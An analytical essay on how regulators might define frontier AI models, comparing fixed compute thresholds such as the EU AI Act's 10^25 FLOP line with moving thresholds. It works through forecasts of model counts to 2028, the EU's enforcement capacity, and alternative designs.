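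Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025 and contains 33 models from twelve developers. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 19 are below the line that Grok-3 would have set. The six above it come from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the same five labs as in the earlier examples. The eight models without an estimate all come from OpenAI and Google, so they would not add a developer. The other seven developers, including Mistral, Nvidia and ByteDance, would have had no model in scope. Meta would have qualified only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

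These results are less precise than they look. When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet back above the line.

The largest training run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Under a rule based on compute, an inefficient developer could therefore raise the frontier cutoff so that more capable rivals fall below it.

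In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. Other labs may well have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. A regulator would need mandatory compute reports from the leading labs to know where its threshold was.

A regulator could measure distance in capability instead. Epoch AI's capability index has no true zero, so one score can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of another, but differences between scores are still meaningful. Suppose the regulator set the line 10 points below the best model. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro led with 155 points, so Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 148, would have been in scope. A line based on compute would have excluded it by a wide margin, because it was trained with far less compute than Grok 4. But the capability line also rises. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro reached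 158.6 points, which would have moved the line to 148.6 and narrowly excluded Kimi K2.5, even though it was no less capable than before.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

The main attraction of a moving threshold is that it gives the regulator a predictable workload. Kumar and Manning tested this by forecasting how many models would exceed fixed and moving thresholds up to 2028. They built the forecast in four steps, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

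Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power used for AI. The compute used to train the models in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Romeo Dean forecast that all AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's forecast three times the weight of the database figure, which produced a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, and added random variation around it.

Next they assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

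The third step sets the size of the largest training run by drawing its share of the training compute of all released models at random from between 5% and 50%. This range is based on past years, when the share ranged from about 10% to 46%, excluding one outlier.

Finally, they spread the training compute over models of different sizes with the formula

A(m) = mᵏ

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, and A(m) is the share of training compute used by models of that size or smaller. In the data, the exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and those between ten and a hundred times smaller get 9%. A program then drew models at random from each size range until it used up that range's compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times and reported the median and the interval containing 90% of the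 results.

As a check, the method was applied to 2020–2023, and all 24 observed counts of released models fell inside its 90% ranges. This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because data from those years also helped shape it and the ranges are wide. In 2021, for example, developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, about twice the method's median estimate of 9 but still inside its range of 5 to 34.

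The next table gives the forecast medians, with the 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year-end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year-end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
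| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By the end of 2028, a median of 165 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, while the number near the frontier stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025. These counts are not directly comparable, because the fixed-threshold columns include every model released to date and the last column includes only one year's releases. The medians imply 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, about three times as many as near the frontier that year.

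### Why the forecast number near the frontier stays flat

The steady 14 to 16 models a year follow largely from the assumptions. Let T be a year's total training compute and M the largest run. If k is 1, models with relative sizes between m and m + dm get the fraction dm of the compute. Each of them uses m × M, so there are (T ÷ M) × (dm ÷ m) of them. Adding these up from m = 1/d to m = 1 gives

number of models within a factor d = ln(d) ÷ λ

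where λ = M ÷ T is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. The growth of computing power has dropped out. The middle of Kumar and Manning's distribution for λ is about 16%, and ln(10) ÷ 0.16 is a little over 14, almost exactly their median. They used the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the result could hardly have changed much.

A regulator's workload can change with the share of all training compute that goes to the largest run. The formula gives about 5 models within a factor of ten of that run if its share is half, and 46 if its share is 5%. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, and the forecast for 2024 is 31. A regulator that hired staff for 15 models a year could easily have half or twice that many to assess.

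Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, chip prices and training length, then drew the sizes of the other models from the historical distribution. Its median scenario has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030. That number falls to 3 if only one or two developers keep investing, and rises to 56 if AI development becomes both lucrative and widespread.

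The numbers of models above fixed thresholds are uncertain for other reasons. If developers devoted 70% to 90% of their compute to training, as in another Epoch AI model, Kumar and Manning's median for 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 would rise from 165 to 221. If much more of the compute went to smaller models, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median would be 359. The database also omits many lesser-known models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

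### Testing the forecast for the end of 2026

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, and it did well at first. The midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. If all of them were above the threshold, the total would be 55 and the forecast would be much too low.

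Nobody appears to have published a complete count for late 2026, so the median of 77 can only be checked roughly. Epoch AI's count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025, about 1.5 models a month. At that pace it would reach 60 by the end of 2026. In the two months before mid-April 2025 it rose by three a month, and at that rate it would reach about 90. Both results are inside the forecast's range of 51 to 119. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, which is also consistent with the forecast.

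The number of models depends on which releases are treated as separate models. From November 2025 to June 2026, at least six releases set new records on Epoch AI's capability index, and four of them were OpenAI models numbered from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list includes only one version from each training run. If all four OpenAI models came from one run, the six releases would add three models to the list.

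The median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP is much harder to test. Epoch AI's list has two such models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 makes three. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The small number of known cases is weak evidence of the true total, because leading developers now publish fewer details about training. The five labs have enough chips for 24 such models. At 40% of the chips' top speed, 24 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 11% of the labs' end-2025 fleets for 100 days.

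Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. Its forecast differs more from Kumar and Manning's for the start of 2028, when Epoch AI expects 80 models and Kumar and Manning expect 47.

### A relative definition with a fixed number

Defining the frontier by comparison predates these forecasts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Since nobody could predict which models would have these capabilities, the paper suggests concentrating on models that advance the state of the art, identified at first by a very large amount of training compute. It admits that its definition is too imprecise for a law. An appendix on legal definitions separately discusses what counts as dangerous enough,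 what counts as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), and which models might turn out to be dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues used being at the frontier as a proxy for a danger that nobody could yet measure. They expected regulators to refine the scope of regulation after learning which training runs produce dangerous capabilities, even in models that are no longer state of the art. A rule based only on distance from the leading model would stop covering those models once they fell far enough behind.

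The EU's AI Act, which legislators agreed in December 2023, mixes the two approaches. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include all models with "high-impact capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act defines these by comparison with the leader, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fixed number. The European Commission can amend this number to reflect the state of the art. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the extra duties could apply to efficient followers such as Kimi K2.5.

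Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a good first filter for selecting these models because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it. The paper argues against using compute to decide which safeguards a model needs, because it is only a crude indicator of risk.

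The threshold has since become a worse fit for the definition. In December 2023 the largest training run was five times the threshold, while Grok 4's was fifty times. A model can now be far behind the leaders and still be presumed to be one of the most advanced. To restore the original distance, the Commission would have to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research centre, recommend that figure. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and argue that 10²⁵ FLOP brings in older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They considered setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run but preferred continuous assessment by an expert body. An automatic threshold would make planning harder because it could move during a training run, which takes two to six months. It might also miss models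 that reach the same capabilities with less compute, and leading labs could time their announcements to shift it. In the earlier example, the developer with 50 units is in scope whatever it announces, but by announcing nothing it would keep its two smallest rivals in scope as well.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to an update. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that legislators amended the Act this year and that it will take full effect in 2028. The 10²⁵ threshold appears to be unchanged.

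The Commission has begun to enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The responsible unit had 36 people when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

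Another study for the research centre, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, stays closer to the Act's definition. It proposes combining benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Experts would update the method every six months. The proposal also includes measures against developers deliberately doing badly on the tests. Because the regulator chooses the reference model, a sudden leap by the leader would not automatically release any developer.

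### A steady caseload against models that are no safer

Whether a small team needs a moving threshold depends on how thoroughly it examines each model. If a full evaluation takes one person two years, a unit of 36 people that did nothing else could complete 18 a year. That would cover the 15 new models that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier in 2026, but not the 32 they expect above 10²⁵ FLOP. If an evaluation takes one person six months, the unit could complete 72 a year and would not need to exclude any of the 32. Developers also do some of the work, because the law requires them to evaluate their own models.

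Staff shortages are a good reason to examine the newest models first, but they are not evidence that the others are safe. The 4-unit model in the example can do everything it could do before someone trained a 50-unit model, and people can still misuse it in the same ways. A regulator has grounds for releasing a model from oversight if it has tested the model or watched its use for two years without serious incidents, but not because a rival has done a large training run.

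Society may adapt to older capabilities (Heim and Koessler; Erben and colleagues), and this can justify a higher threshold. But the size of the largest training run doesn't measure how much society has adapted.

Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the line is at 5 × 10²⁵, so every model with the capability is in scope. The largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. If the largest runs, and the line with them, grow 4.5-fold a year while the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, developers can reach the capability below the line after little more than three months. After a year, the line is at 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the capability takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, less than a sixth as much.

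Some changes would limit the effect of a single large run. Erben and colleagues mention tying the line to the overall trend among frontier models instead of the largest one. Using the second-largest run would be simpler. In the example, that run is 4 units at first, which puts the line at 0.4. After the newcomer arrives, the second-largest run is 10 units and the line rises to 1. That is still below every existing model, so nobody drops out until a second developer trains a similarly large model. A regulator could also go by rank. Epoch AI does this, calling a model a frontier model if it was among the five largest when it was released. A 50-unit run could then push out at most one rival. But a single developer could fill all five places with its own models, so the regulator would have to rank developers instead.

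None of these changes keeps an older model in scope permanently, because the second-largest run and the fifth place also move up. A regulator could instead use the line only to decide which new models to examine first, and keep the duties to report incidents and prevent theft until a test shows that a model no longer needs them. More models would then stay regulated, perhaps approaching the 165 that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2028, but most would need only occasional attention. After the 50-unit run, the models with 4 and 2 units would wait longer for their evaluations, and they would stay regulated until they passed.
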